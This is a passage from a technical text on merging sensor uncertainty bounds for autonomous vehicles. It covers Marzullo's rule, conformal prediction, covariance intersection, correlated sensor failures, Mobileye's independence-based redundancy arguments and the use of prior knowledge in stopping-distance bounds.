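The errors of the three sources may be related in unknown ways, but some limits on the combined miss probability hold regardless. The intersection of two intervals misses the true distance if either interval does, so by the union bound its miss probability is at most 5% + 5% = 10%. The union misses only if both intervals do, which is no more likely than one of them missing, so its miss probability is at most 5%.

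For two out of three, let N be the number of wrong intervals. Expected values add up even when the errors are related, so the expected value of N is at most 3 × 0.05 = 0.15. The combined interval can miss only if N is at least 2, and every such case contributes at least 2 to the average. Therefore

2 · P(N ≥ 2) ≤ 0.15, so P(N ≥ 2) ≤ 7.5%.

The same argument for n sources and f tolerated faults gives

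P(miss) ≤ (α₁ + α₂ + … + αₙ)/(f + 1).

| Rule | Sources assumed right | Combined bound on d | Top speed | Miss probability at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection, camera and lidar | both | [50, 54] m | 20.0 m/s | 10% |
| Intersection, all three | all three | [50, 52] m | 20.0 m/s | 15% |
| Marzullo, all three, f = 1 | at least two | [44, 54] m | 18.6 m/s | 7.5% |
| Enclosing interval, camera and lidar | at least one | [30, 58] m | 15.0 m/s | 5% |

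The lidar alone would permit 20 m/s with a miss probability of 5%. On these figures, combining it with the camera by intersection adds another 5% with no apparent benefit, because intersection in effect chooses a source after seeing the readings. The lower end of an intersection is always the highest of the sources' lower ends, so the rule follows whichever source is most optimistic at that moment. The lidar's 5% holds if a designer commits to the lidar before seeing any readings, but not if a program relies on it because it currently permits the highest speed.

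Marzullo's rule, at 7.5%, also has a weaker guarantee than any single source, but it helps when a stated α is false. If a fault makes the lidar wrong all the time, a vehicle that relies on the lidar alone has no protection. With f = 1, the combined interval still misses only when the camera or the radar is wrong too, which has a probability of at most 10%.

Gasparin and Ramdas (2024), in *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote*, derive the same limits in statistics. They consider K sets, each with miss probability α, which may come from conformal predictors that share data. A point stays in the merged set if more than half of the K sets contain it. The merged set misses with probability at most 2α. For odd K the limit tightens to 2αK/(K + 1), which is again 7.5% for three sets at 5%. They also give an example, from earlier work, in which the limit is exact. With three sources, suppose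 each pair fails together 2.5% of the time while the third source is right, so that each source is wrong 5% of the time and the majority is wrong 7.5% of the time. The majority would be wrong 5% of the time if the three sets were always identical, and about 0.7% of the time if their errors were independent.

A majority vote can leave separate pieces. In the faulty-lidar case it would keep [30, 30.1] m and [44, 52] m. Marzullo's rule would fill in the gap between them, which can only add coverage. Gasparin and Ramdas show that no gap arises if all the intervals share at least one point, and that the merged set is never wider than the widest interval. With three sources, Marzullo's interval is never wider than the widest source interval either, because each of its ends lies in at least two of the three intervals, so at least one of them contains both ends. If all the intervals have the same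 width and share a point, the vote gives the interval around the median estimate. This provides a guarantee for the simple practice of taking the middle of three readings.

These limits also apply to whole runs if a source counts as wrong when its interval misses at any moment. If each source's bound holds throughout a run with a probability of at least 95%, the probability that the two-out-of-three result ever misses is again at most 7.5%. Gasparin and Ramdas prove the equivalent for confidence sequences, intervals that shrink as data arrive and are valid at all times simultaneously.

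They can bring the miss probability back to 5% by choosing the number of required votes at random. With three sources, the rule picks the union, the two-out-of-three vote or the intersection with a probability of one third each. If one source is wrong, only the intersection misses, so the chance of a miss is one third, and if two are wrong it is two thirds. On average, the miss probability equals the average share of wrong sources, which is at most 5%. They recommend randomisation for automated pipelines but not where a person could repeat the draw until the result suits them. A vehicle that draws again at every decision has a similar problem. At ten decisions a second, it would have a 98% chance of picking the intersection at least once in the first second, and over a drive its miss probability would approach the intersection's 15%. To avoid this, it would have to draw once per drive and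 keep the result.

### Dividing a total α among the sources

In practice, a designer starts with the permitted total miss probability α and then chooses the sources' shares α₁, …, αₙ. For an intersection, the shares must add up to α. *Multi-Scale Conformal Prediction* (Baheri and Amiri Shahbazi, 2025) proves this for conformal sets that describe the same data at several levels of detail, again using the union bound. For Marzullo's rule, the shares may add up to (f + 1)α.

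Smaller shares need more calibration data. By the rank formula, a finite bound needs at least 1/αₖ − 1 calibration examples for source k. For a total of 5% divided equally:

| Rule | Share per source | Calibration examples per source, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection of two | 2.5% | 39 |
| Intersection of three | 1.67% | 59 |
| Marzullo, three sources, f = 1 | 3.33% | 29 |
| Enclosing interval | 5% | 19 |

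The camera in the earlier example had only 19 calibration images, which is enough for the last row and no other.

The shares don't have to be equal. Suppose at 2.5% each, the lidar interval widens to [49, 59] m and the camera interval to [27, 57] m. They intersect in [49, 57] m, and the top speed is 19.8 m/s. If the designer had given the lidar the whole 5%, its interval alone would have allowed 20 m/s. For a stopping distance, giving a source a share helps only if its interval sometimes has the highest lower end, as a camera's might when the lidar gets a poor reflection. Engineers can compare divisions by computing the top speeds each would have allowed on separate data. As with the score, they have to fix the division before they look at the calibration errors.

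### Intervals that do not meet

If the camera reports [30, 54] m and the lidar [56, 64] m, no distance is in both intervals. The obstacle has only one true distance, so at least one source must be wrong. This is certain and does not depend on α, but it does not show which source is wrong. The camera may have underestimated the distance, the lidar may have overestimated it, or both may be wrong.

The program can then switch to the enclosing interval, here [30, 64] m, and reduce the speed to 15 m/s. This does not raise the 10% limit on the miss probability, because the intersection is empty only when at least one source is wrong. Over many readings, the frequency of conflicts also helps check the stated miss probabilities. If both are true, the intersection should be empty in at most 10% of readings.

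A radar reading of [44, 52] m would agree with the camera and suggest that the lidar is wrong. That inference assumes that at most one source is wrong. If the camera and radar share a mounting bracket that was bent in a minor collision, they may agree and both be wrong. Agreement alone is weak evidence that the sources are right. If the obstacle is at 35 m, for example, the original three intervals still have [50, 52] m in common, although two of them are wrong.

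A very narrow intersection can also be misleading. If the lidar reported [53.5, 61.5] m, its interval would overlap only the last half metre of the camera's. The intersection, [53.5, 54] m, looks very precise and permits 20.8 m/s, but it is narrow because the sources almost contradict each other. The width of an intersection is therefore a poor measure of confidence.

Identifying which source is wrong requires further information. *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (Tian, Li and Zhong, 2026) considers an attacker who may have compromised several sensors and keeps the false readings plausible. The paper assumes that some sensors are secure and that all noise stays within known limits. The method uses the secure sensors to compute the set of outputs possible without an attack, and it computes another set for each hypothesis about which sensors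 are compromised. While these sets overlap, a reading may fit more than one explanation, so the method adds small, bounded disturbances to the control commands to separate them. Once the sets no longer overlap, the method is guaranteed to detect the compromised sensors. Tian, Li and Zhong tested it in simulation on a drone with false satellite-positioning and lidar data. To use this method, a road vehicle would need a secure sensor and room for the extra movements.

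### A radio tag and a camera

*Safety Assurance for Autonomous Systems with Multiple Sensor Modalities* (Balakrishnan, Bernard and colleagues, 2024) uses agreement between two sensor sources as evidence of accuracy. In its simulated factory, workers walk among robot arms, and each robot must stop if a worker enters the zone around it. Every worker wears an ultra-wideband radio tag that gives a position every 20 ms, and cameras with a neural network locate the workers every 200 ms. The two sources count as consistent if their positions for a worker have stayed within 0.05 m of each other for the last 0.5 s. While they are consistent, the robots work normally. If they disagree, the controller assumes that the worker may have moved at top speed since the last agreement.

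The claim under test was that if the tag and camera agree in this sense, the measured position has been within 0.8 m of the true one throughout the window. The permitted error is 16 times the permitted disagreement of 5 cm. Balakrishnan and colleagues simulated five workers and five robots moving along random collision-free paths in runs of 60 s, and used 1,000 runs for calibration. They write δ = 0.05 for both the distance threshold (5 cm) and the failure probability (5%), but a designer could change one without changing the other.

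A run's score depends on the margin by which the claim holds. Conformal prediction gave a margin of at least 0.098 with 95% probability. Because this is above zero, the paper concludes that the claim holds in a new run with at least 95% probability.

The claim "if the tag and camera agree, the position is accurate" is also true whenever they disagree. Its margin is the larger of two numbers, the disagreement minus 0.05 m and 0.8 m minus the position error, so a disagreement of 0.15 m gives the same margin as a position error of 0.7 m. Suppose the tag and camera agreed in only 10% of runs, and the position was off by more than 0.8 m in half of those. The claim would still hold in 95% of all runs, but a controller that trusted agreement would be wrong in half the runs where they agreed. The published result does not rule this out. To limit the error rate given agreement, engineers could calibrate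 only on windows in which the sources agree, just as they can calibrate separately for each region of the state space.

Agreement between the tag and the camera may also be less reliable in a real factory than in the simulation. The simulation models tag error as Gaussian noise added to the true position, with parameters from the specifications of commercial systems, so the data include no shared cause of tag and camera errors.

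### Calibrating after fusion, and missing inputs

A system can also merge the sensor data first and calibrate the single output, rather than combine finished intervals. The usual conformal guarantee then applies to the merged estimate at the full α, which doesn't have to be divided among sources. Garcia-Ceja (2024), in *Multi-View Conformal Learning for Heterogeneous Sensor Fusion*, compared both approaches on activity recognition, where the output is a set of possible activities and smaller sets are better. One dataset combined sound and wrist accelerometer data for seven household tasks, such as sweeping and brushing teeth. The target coverage was 95%.

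| Method | Coverage | Average number of activities in the set |
|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 95.6% | 2.64 |
| Accelerometer only | 95.4% | 1.58 |
| Intersection of the two calibrated sets | 94.0% | 1.22 |
| Merged by a further model, then calibrated | 94.9% | 1.17 |

Garcia-Ceja calls the intersection "semi-conformal" because it loses the 95% guarantee. The union bound still guarantees 90%, and the measured loss of coverage was much smaller than the bound allows. On a second dataset, with three kinds of sensor, the intersection's reported coverage was 96.7%, higher than for any single sensor. A true intersection cannot contain the right answer more often than its input sets do, so the evaluation apparently replaced empty intersections with a best guess. In a vehicle, this would hide conflicts between sources when it is important to detect them.

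Some fusion methods use conformal scores without producing a bound. In *Cocoon*, Cho, Cao and colleagues (2024) compute an uncertainty score for the camera and lidar data on each object and use it to weight the two. They found that the best ratio for small, distant objects by day was 7:3 in favour of the camera, but that the lidar should get more weight at night. When the camera malfunctioned, adjusting the weights this way improved a standard measure of detection accuracy by 15% compared with fixed weights. Better accuracy can lead to tighter intervals later, but the weighted estimate has no stated miss probability until somebody calibrates it.

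Calibration after fusion is less reliable when a sensor drops out. The calibration errors were measured with all inputs present, and errors without the camera, for example, are probably larger. Moayedikia (2026), in *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities*, therefore calibrates separately for every combination of inputs. M inputs have 2^M − 1 combinations, so three sensors need seven thresholds. At α = 5%, each combination needs at least 19 calibration examples, as before, and about 100 for a stable threshold. For stable thresholds, three sensors therefore need around 700 examples, and ten need over 100,000. For five or more inputs, Moayedikia suggests pooling similar combinations when examples are scarce, but the guarantee then applies only to the pooled group.

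The method reached its target coverage for every combination in the tests, and it reduced the gap in coverage between complete and incomplete inputs compared with a single threshold on the same network. The benchmarks were synthetic data with four inputs, written digits paired with spoken ones, sentiment in video clips, and humour in TED talks, and none of them involves robots. The guarantee can easily fail, even on synthetic data. An early version of the synthetic test generated the class centres separately for the calibration and test data, which broke exchangeability and invalidated the guarantee until Moayedikia corrected it.

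The benchmarks remove inputs at random, so a missing input is unrelated to the difficulty of the example. In a vehicle, the two are often related, since a camera may fail because of low sun or heavy rain, and rain can also degrade the lidar. If engineers create their "no camera" group by deleting camera images from dry-day recordings, the resulting threshold may be too small for actual camera failures, so they would need recordings of those failures.

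The set rules need no extra thresholds for a missing source, because it can count as an interval that contains every distance and so is never wrong. If the radar drops out under Marzullo's rule with f = 1, the combined interval grows from [44, 54] m to the camera and lidar's enclosing interval, [30, 58] m. The top speed falls from 18.6 to 15 m/s, and the limit on the miss probability falls from 7.5% to 5%. A program that required the two remaining sources to agree would permit 20 m/s, so the vehicle would speed up after losing a sensor. In either case, the 5% figures for the camera and lidar must still hold when the radar is absent, and rain or a power fault that disables the radar may make them false.

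## When the sources' errors are related

The limits for the set rules hold for any relation between the sources' errors, including the worst one. If the errors were independent, so that a miss by one source didn't change the chance of a miss by another, engineers could multiply the miss probabilities. For sources that each miss 5% of the time, doing so would lower some limits a lot and others very little.

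| Event that can defeat the rule | If errors are independent | Under any dependence, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and lidar both miss (enclosing interval) | 0.25% | 5% |
| At least two of three sources miss (Marzullo, f = 1) | 0.725% | 7.5% |
| Camera or lidar misses (intersection) | 9.75% | 10% |

Independence barely lowers the intersection's failure rate. Related errors can lower it more. If the camera and lidar always missed at the same moments, the intersection would fail only 5% of the time. For the enclosing interval, the failure rates in the two columns differ by a factor of 20. Dependence therefore matters most where a designer claims redundancy, that is, that one source will be right when another is wrong.

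### What a small correlation costs

Suppose two sources each miss with probability ε. Give each source a score of 1 when it misses and 0 when it doesn't. The variance of such a score is ε(1 − ε), and the covariance of the two scores is P(both miss) − ε². The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the variance, so

P(both miss) = ε² + ρε(1 − ε).

With ε = 0.001, independent sources both miss one time in a million. A correlation of ρ = 0.1, which most statisticians would call weak, raises this to about one in 10,000, so the second source lowers the miss probability by a factor of 10 instead of 1,000. Improving both sources doesn't restore the lost benefit. At ε = 0.00001 and the same correlation, the second source still lowers the miss probability by only a factor of 10, instead of 100,000. When ε is much smaller than ρ, ρ is approximately the probability that one source misses when the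 other does.

Two sources can be correlated without any link between them. Suppose a camera and a lidar both have the miss rates of the earlier weather example (1% on clear images, 41% on the rainy tenth, 5% overall), and that their misses are independent once the weather is known. Then

P(both miss) = 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² = 1.69%,

nearly seven times the 0.25% that independence predicts, and the correlation is 0.30. This is a common-cause failure, in which one condition makes several sources fail together. Even the correct average of 1.69% is misleading on a rainy night, when both sources miss 16.8% of the time.

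Sensor errors can also share causes other than weather. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) finds that the usual assumption of independence is reasonable for an isolated disturbance, such as direct sun that blinds a camera while the radar still measures range. The assumption can fail for software faults, such as frozen frames or delays, which corrupt the data before fusion. It can also fail when an outside disturbance combines with wear or a sensor that has drifted out of position. The symptoms may then resemble ordinary clutter, so the fusion software accepts them as objects, and fault detectors designed for single faults may miss them.

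Multiplying uncertainties can also understate the risk when a system collects evidence step by step. *Functional Uncertainty in Real-Time Safety-Critical Systems* (Baruah, Burns and Griffin, 2022) considers a robot that must check before a deadline that its path is clear. The robot runs one detection component after another and multiplies their uncertainties until the product is small enough. In the paper's example, three components guarantee uncertainties of 10⁻³, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵. If these are probabilities of independent errors, the probability that all the components are wrong is 10⁻⁷ after two and 10⁻¹² after three. Without independence, that probability is only guaranteed to be no larger than the smallest single figure, which is 10⁻⁴ after two components and 10⁻⁵ after three. Baruah and colleagues state independence as an assumption. They also see an advantage in letting a later component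 use an earlier one's results, as lidar and camera software can, but the later component may then inherit the earlier one's errors.

### Averaging estimates with unknown correlation

Many systems don't combine finished intervals. They average the estimates and compute a variance for the result. Suppose two sources both report 42 m and each has an error variance of 4 m². The variance of their average is

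(4 + 4 + 2ρ · 4)/4 = 2 + 2ρ.

Software that assumes independence will compute a variance of 2. At a correlation of 0.9 the true variance is 3.8, so the second source barely reduces the variance. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the computed 95% interval of ±2.8 m misses the true value 15.5% of the time. The relative discrepancy is larger for wider intervals. An interval extending five computed standard deviations on each side would miss about 3 times in 10,000, rather than the expected 6 times in 10 million.

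*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists situations in which the correlation between errors is unknown. Several robots may exchange estimates over a network, separate programs may follow the same object with different sensors, or a system may use one map more than once. In an extreme case, a robot receives its own estimate back from its neighbours ten times. If it treats the copies as independent measurements, it reduces its stated variance from 4 to 0.36 without measuring anything new.

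Assuming a high correlation as a precaution can make the combined estimate less accurate. *On the Equivalence of the General Covariance Union* (2010) explains that engineers can safely overstate a variance but have no comparable way to overstate a covariance between sources. For example, if two sources have variances of 4 and 9 and an assumed correlation of 0.9, the formula for the best weighted average gives the better source a weight of 1.64 and the worse one −0.64, because subtracting the worse estimate should cancel part of the shared error. The calculated variance is 3.1. If the errors are actually independent, the subtraction cancels no error and the true variance is 14.4, larger than that of either source alone.

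Covariance intersection avoids the problem with a formula that holds for every possible correlation. Let x₁ and x₂ be the two estimates, which may contain several quantities, and P₁ and P₂ their covariance matrices. The fused estimate x and its covariance P are

P⁻¹ = wP₁⁻¹ + (1 − w)P₂⁻¹

x = P(wP₁⁻¹x₁ + (1 − w)P₂⁻¹x₂),

where w is a weight between 0 and 1, which engineers usually choose to make P as small as possible. According to *State Estimation* (2026), the result is consistent for every such w, meaning that P never understates the true error covariance. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016) gives the condition: P₁ and P₂ must themselves be upper bounds on the sources' true error covariances. If a camera network reports a variance of 4 and its real variance in rain is 9, covariance intersection offers no protection.

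For the two distance estimates with variance 4, the formula gives P = 4 for any weight w, which is right for a correlation of 1 and slightly cautious for 0.9. If one source has a smaller variance, the best w selects that source alone. Fusion starts to help when the sources are accurate in different directions. Suppose a camera has a variance of 1 m² sideways and 16 m² in distance, and a radar has the reverse. With w = ½, covariance intersection gives a variance of about 1.9 m² in both directions.

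Assuming independent errors would have given 0.94 m², half as much. *State Estimation* attributes this pessimism to the method treating all data as totally correlated, so that it cannot use any independent information they contain. The effect in the stopping example is small if the errors are normally distributed. The lower end of the 95% interval is 38.1 m instead of 39.2 m, and the top speed is 17.2 m/s instead of 17.5 m/s. The effect is larger if the shape of the error distribution is unknown. By Chebyshev's inequality, a mean squared error of 4 m² then guarantees 95% coverage only for an interval of ±8.9 m, and the top speed falls to 15.9 m/s.

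*Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (2025) defines a bound as conservative if, for a chosen fusion rule, it is at least as large as the true fused covariance for every error covariance the engineers consider possible. Ruling out some of these possibilities makes the bound tighter. Split covariance intersection does this by dividing each error into a part that may be correlated and a part known to be independent. If two estimates each have a variance of 4 m², of which 1 m² may be correlated and 3 m² is independent, their average has a variance of at most 2.5 m². The engineers have to justify this division, which is easier for electronic noise in two receivers than for the mistakes of two neural networks.

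### Mobileye's two subsystems

Mobileye has built an architecture on the claim that its subsystems fail independently. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes two development cars, one that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone. Different sensors usually supply different parts of one model of the surroundings. Mobileye instead has each subsystem detect everything and build a complete model, so the vehicle can continue on one if the other fails. In Mobileye's *AV safety demands True Redundancy*, chief executive Amnon Shashua compares this to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely they are to crash at the same time.

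Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, a paper from Mobileye's then owner Intel, supplies the arithmetic. He estimates that a human driver causes an injury accident about once in 50,000 hours. A system that managed a million hours between failures would be 20 times better, but a fleet of a million such vehicles would still have an accident every hour. Weast therefore sets a target of 10⁷ hours, which no developer could realistically prove by driving. Two independent subsystems that each fail once in 10⁴ hours would reach 10⁸ hours together, and 100 test vehicles could demonstrate 10⁴ hours in a few months. (He calls the result 10,000 times safer than a human driver, but on his own figures it is 2,000 times.)

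If the failures are independent, this calculation is cautious, because it counts any two failures in the same hour as simultaneous. If each lasted one second, they would overlap only about once in 180 billion hours. Physical differences between the sensors also give some support for independence. Weast mentions mud on a camera lens and metal plates that confuse a radar, and neither affects the other sensor in the same way. Mobileye adds a second layer of redundancy inside each subsystem, where different algorithms perform the same critical task. Its camera subsystem, for instance, finds vehicles both by recognising patterns in one image and by triangulating between several.

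Mobileye says that a system which fuses its sensors before it builds a model needs hundreds of millions of hours of validation data for every software update, while separate subsystems need only tens of thousands. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which describes the safety work behind BMW's motorway traffic-jam system, applies the same reasoning to an example in which a camera, a lidar and a radar trigger braking when at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians, which gives estimated miss probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002 after allowing for the limited sample. If the sensors miss pedestrians independently, the vote fails with a probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. A test of the whole system would need about 100,000 successful stops to support the same figure.

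This hundredfold saving comes from the independence assumption. Without it, the same three miss probabilities only limit the vote's failure rate to at most 0.3%, about 270 times the figure calculated with independence. The BMW framework describes its calculation as a first analysis and has a separate step for dependent performance.

Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz explain in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility* that Mobileye follows the majority when three sensors disagree about whether the car must brake hard. If each sensor is wrong with probability at most ε and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability of order ε². But majority voting needs a yes-or-no question, because three systems that predict a lane's position may give three different answers.

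The Primary-Guardian-Fallback rule extends the vote to such cases. The Primary predicts the lane, the Guardian judges whether that prediction is valid, and the Fallback makes its own prediction. The car uses the Primary's lane if the Guardian accepts it and the Fallback's lane otherwise. The result can be wrong in three ways:

- the Primary is wrong and the Guardian accepts it;
- the Primary is wrong, the Guardian rejects it, and the Fallback is wrong;
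- the Primary is right, the Guardian rejects it, and the Fallback is wrong.

Every case requires at least two failures. If all three systems fail independently with probability ε, the cases add up to

ε² + ε²(1 − ε) + ε²(1 − ε) = 3ε² − 2ε³,

exactly as for a majority of three. For ε = 0.001 this is about 3 in a million.

Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz also give a reason for not training one large network on all the sensor data. In their simplified model, radar and lidar are easy to learn from, the camera is hard, and each is wrong with an independent probability ε. A single network soon learns to use radar and lidar and reaches an error of ε. To improve further, it must learn to use the camera when radar and lidar disagree, but this happens in only about 2ε of the examples. Its error therefore stays at ε for about 1/ε times as long as it would take to learn the camera task separately. Three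 separately trained systems with a majority vote easily reach an error of order ε². This is a good argument for training the systems separately, but it does not show that real errors are independent, because the model assumes that they are.

### Testing the independence premise

If the errors may be related in any way, the Primary-Guardian-Fallback rule has the same upper limit on its error rate as two-out-of-three voting, 1.5ε. At ε = 0.001 that is 0.15%, compared with 0.1% for each system alone. Exact independence isn't necessary, though. If no pair fails together more than c times as often as independence predicts, the fused error rate is at most 3cε², so a c of 2 or 3 would do little harm.

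Weast's target allows very little dependence between the subsystems' failures. The camera subsystem fails once in 10,000 hours, and the complete system is allowed to fail at most once in 10 million hours. The radar-lidar subsystem can therefore fail during at most one in 1,000 of the camera's failures. If it fails during one in ten, the complete system averages only 100,000 hours between failures, twice the human figure. The comparison with two phones omits common causes of failure, such as the owner falling into a lake with both phones.

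Engineers cannot estimate this share by testing the subsystems on separate drives. To show with 95% confidence that it is at most one in 1,000, they would need to observe about 3,000 camera failures with no simultaneous failure of radar and lidar. At one camera failure per 10,000 hours, that would take 30 million hours, as long as directly testing the complete system at the same confidence. Staging difficult conditions would produce failures faster, but engineers would then need to know how often each condition occurs on the road. Mobileye can use billions of miles of camera data from cars with its driver-assistance systems, but the data help here only if those cars also carry the radar and lidar.

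Mobileye writes that dividing the sensors by type "increases the 'independence'" of the subsystems, but the multiplication that follows requires full independence. Heavy rain may still degrade cameras and lidar together, although the radar in the second subsystem should suffer less. The two subsystems may also share a map or a power supply. *The Safety Shell* (2023) notes that a second model of the surroundings catches an error only if it doesn't make the same error at the same time, and warns about intertwined development of the normal and safety models.

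Shared training data may also link the sources' errors. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz describe software that labels recordings automatically, using powerful sensors and later frames, and a large offline network that trains smaller ones for different products. This makes labelled data cheaper. If the same labels serve both subsystems and omit some unusual kind of obstacle, both may learn to ignore it. A Guardian with the same training may also accept the Primary's mistake. If the test data have the same omission, the results will not show that both subsystems miss the obstacle.

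By 2024 the company no longer presented the average time between failures as enough on its own. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) also requires developers to eliminate unreasonable risk and to be open about which risks they count as unreasonable. These requirements do not establish how often the subsystems fail together.

### Measured joint failures

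In the clearest recent measurement, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (*Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, 2026) ran a camera-only network and a lidar-only network on the same scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. For each of 187,544 labelled objects, they recorded whether each network had found it. If the networks' misses were independent, the joint miss rate would be the product of their separate miss rates. The correlation follows from the difference between that product and the measured joint rate.

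| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% | 0.51 |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% | 0.40 |

Adding the camera to the lidar reduces the share of missed objects within 10 m from 15.6% to 5.2%. The two networks also have different strengths. For example, 16.8% of traffic cones were detected only by the camera, compared with 2.9% of trucks. But in every distance band, both networks miss the same object more often than they would if their errors were independent. When the camera misses an object within 10 m, the lidar also misses it 28% of the time, compared with 16% for all objects in that range.

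Distance alone cannot explain the excess, since the excess remains within each distance band. Other properties of an object can also cause both networks to miss it. For example, both missed 82% of distant pedestrians with few lidar returns. Cao and colleagues found that distance and a low number of lidar returns together affect detection more than the sum of their separate effects. The networks probably also learned from the same nuScenes training labels, as is usual for this benchmark, and the data are not enough to separate that influence from the difficulty of the objects.

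These high miss rates are not those of a complete vehicle. The test used no radar, took each frame separately and included objects at any distance. It also counted a detection as a miss if the predicted box did not overlap the labelled one by a set amount. Cao and colleagues did not analyse weather or lighting, because the datasets record them for whole scenes and not for each object. The joint figures therefore average over all the conditions in the recordings.

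These numbers are also hard to apply to systems that rarely fail. Within 10 m, joint misses are 1.8 times as frequent as under independence, and the correlation is 0.16. Both figures describe the same data, but they lead to very different predictions for Weast's two subsystems, which each fail once in 10⁴ hours. If the ratio of 1.8 still applied, the pair would fail once in about 56 million hours, well beyond his target, but if the correlation of 0.16 still applied, it would fail once in about 62,000 hours, little better than his figure for a human driver.

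The ratio could not have been very large in this test, because two sources that each miss 16% of objects can fail together at most about six times as often as independence predicts. For two sources that each fail once in 10,000 hours, the limit is 10,000 times. Better detectors might remove the shared failures first, or they might remove the ordinary ones and leave mainly those caused by fog, hidden objects or missing labels. Cao and colleagues found that joint misses became less frequent as either network improved, but their networks still missed far too many objects to show which kind of failure would remain.

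## Adding prior knowledge

A second sensor helps only to the extent that it fails at different times from the first. Prior knowledge does not depend on current sensor readings, so it can tighten a bound even in fog or glare, but it can be false or out of date. Its four main kinds affect a bound in different ways.

| Kind of knowledge | Effect on the bound | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physical limits on motion | Limit how fast an old bound has to grow | The assumed limit is too low |
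| Earlier estimates | Supply another set to intersect with the current one | The estimate concerned a different object |
| Maps and traffic rules | Remove positions and movements | The map is incomplete, or somebody breaks a rule |
| Weather and other conditions | Select the error bound that applies | The system misjudges the condition |

### Removing states or reweighting them

Prior knowledge can be a hard constraint, which removes states from the bound, or a Bayesian prior, which gives each state a weight that later readings can change.

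Suppose that obstacles on a certain road are typically 60 m away when the camera first reports them, with a standard deviation of 5 m. The camera's error has a standard deviation of 6 m, and both follow normal distributions. Bayes' rule weights each figure by the inverse of its variance, so a reading of 42 m gives an estimate of

(60/25 + 42/36)/(1/25 + 1/36) = 52.6 m,

with a 95% interval of [45.1, 60.2] m. The top speed in the stopping example rises from 15.0 m/s on the camera alone to 18.9 m/s. If this particular obstacle really is at 42 m, the vehicle hits it at 5.6 m/s. The 95% is an average over all obstacles that follow the prior, and it doesn't hold for the unusually near ones.

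More data can outweigh the prior. The mean of 16 independent readings has a standard deviation of only 1.5 m. If that mean is 42 m, the estimate drops to 43.5 m.

A hard constraint never weakens like this. If a designer rules out any obstacle nearer than 50 m, the camera's interval of [30, 54] m shrinks to [50, 54] m. The vehicle may then drive at 20 m/s, with no sign of an error. After 16 readings the camera's interval is about [39, 45] m, and the conflict becomes visible because no distance in that interval satisfies the constraint. A false hard constraint is therefore most difficult to notice when the sensors are imprecise, which is also when designers most want prior knowledge.

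Physical limits justify hard constraints better than habits do. Priors suit known frequencies, such as the fault rates used in satellite navigation. Koschi and Althoff (2020), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, prefer hard constraints for predicting other road users, because probability distributions usually don't strictly bound everything a road user might do, and a proof of safety needs such a bound.

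### Carrying an earlier bound forward

A bound from half a second ago is still informative, because nothing on the road can have moved far since. Suppose the distance to an obstacle was then in the interval [l, u]. The vehicle has since driven towards it at speed v for a time t, and the obstacle moves at no more than w in either direction. The distance must now be in

[l − (v + w)t, u − (v − w)t].

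With l = 60 m, v = 15 m/s, w = 3 m/s and t = 0.5 s, the lower end is 60 − 18 · 0.5 = 51 m. Marzullo's rule gave [44, 54] m for the current readings, so the intersection is [51, 54] m. For an obstacle that is now stationary, the top speed rises from 18.6 to 20.2 m/s. (If the obstacle may keep approaching at 3 m/s while the vehicle brakes, the stopping rule has to allow for that too, and the speeds are 15.8 and 17.4 m/s.)

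The older bound has its own miss probability, which designers must add to that of the current interval. If the 60 m bound misses 5% of the time and the current interval up to 7.5%, their intersection can miss up to 12.5% of the time. If the system intersects each new bound with all the previous ones, and each can miss 7.5% of the time, the limit on the combined miss probability exceeds 100% at the fourteenth bound. Bounds calibrated on whole runs avoid this accumulation, as the whole-room calibration of Dixit and colleagues did.

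The calculation also assumes that both bounds describe the same object. Suppose the earlier estimate was for a parked van, and a cyclist has since come out of a driveway 45 m ahead. The current interval of [44, 54] m contains the cyclist's distance, but the intersection of [51, 54] m doesn't. If the cyclist stopped there, a vehicle driving at 20.2 m/s would hit them at 7.7 m/s. Designers can add the probability of such a mix-up to the total, but an average rate understates the danger, because mix-ups are most likely when a new object appears.

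A system that carries forward empty space instead of objects doesn't have to match objects between observations. If it saw a clear strip of road 6 m wide, and nothing moves faster than 3 m/s, then after 0.5 s the middle 3 m must still be clear, even if something has entered from the sides. After one second the whole strip may be occupied. *An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments* (Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) assumes that nothing moves, so the clear space never shrinks. The robot treats all the space it has not yet sensed as an obstacle and adds each newly observed free area to the earlier ones. The paper also assumes perfect perception within the sensor's range.

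### Hidden road users

On a road with traffic, a road user may emerge from unseen space, so treating that space as a solid obstacle isn't enough. The usual approach is to assume a road user is at the edge of the visible area, bound their speed, and compute the reachable set.

Suppose a bend limits the view to s metres, and a hidden road user may be coming towards the vehicle at up to w. The vehicle takes 0.5 + v/5 seconds to stop, so it can stop before they meet if

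0.5v + v²/10 + w(0.5 + v/5) ≤ s.

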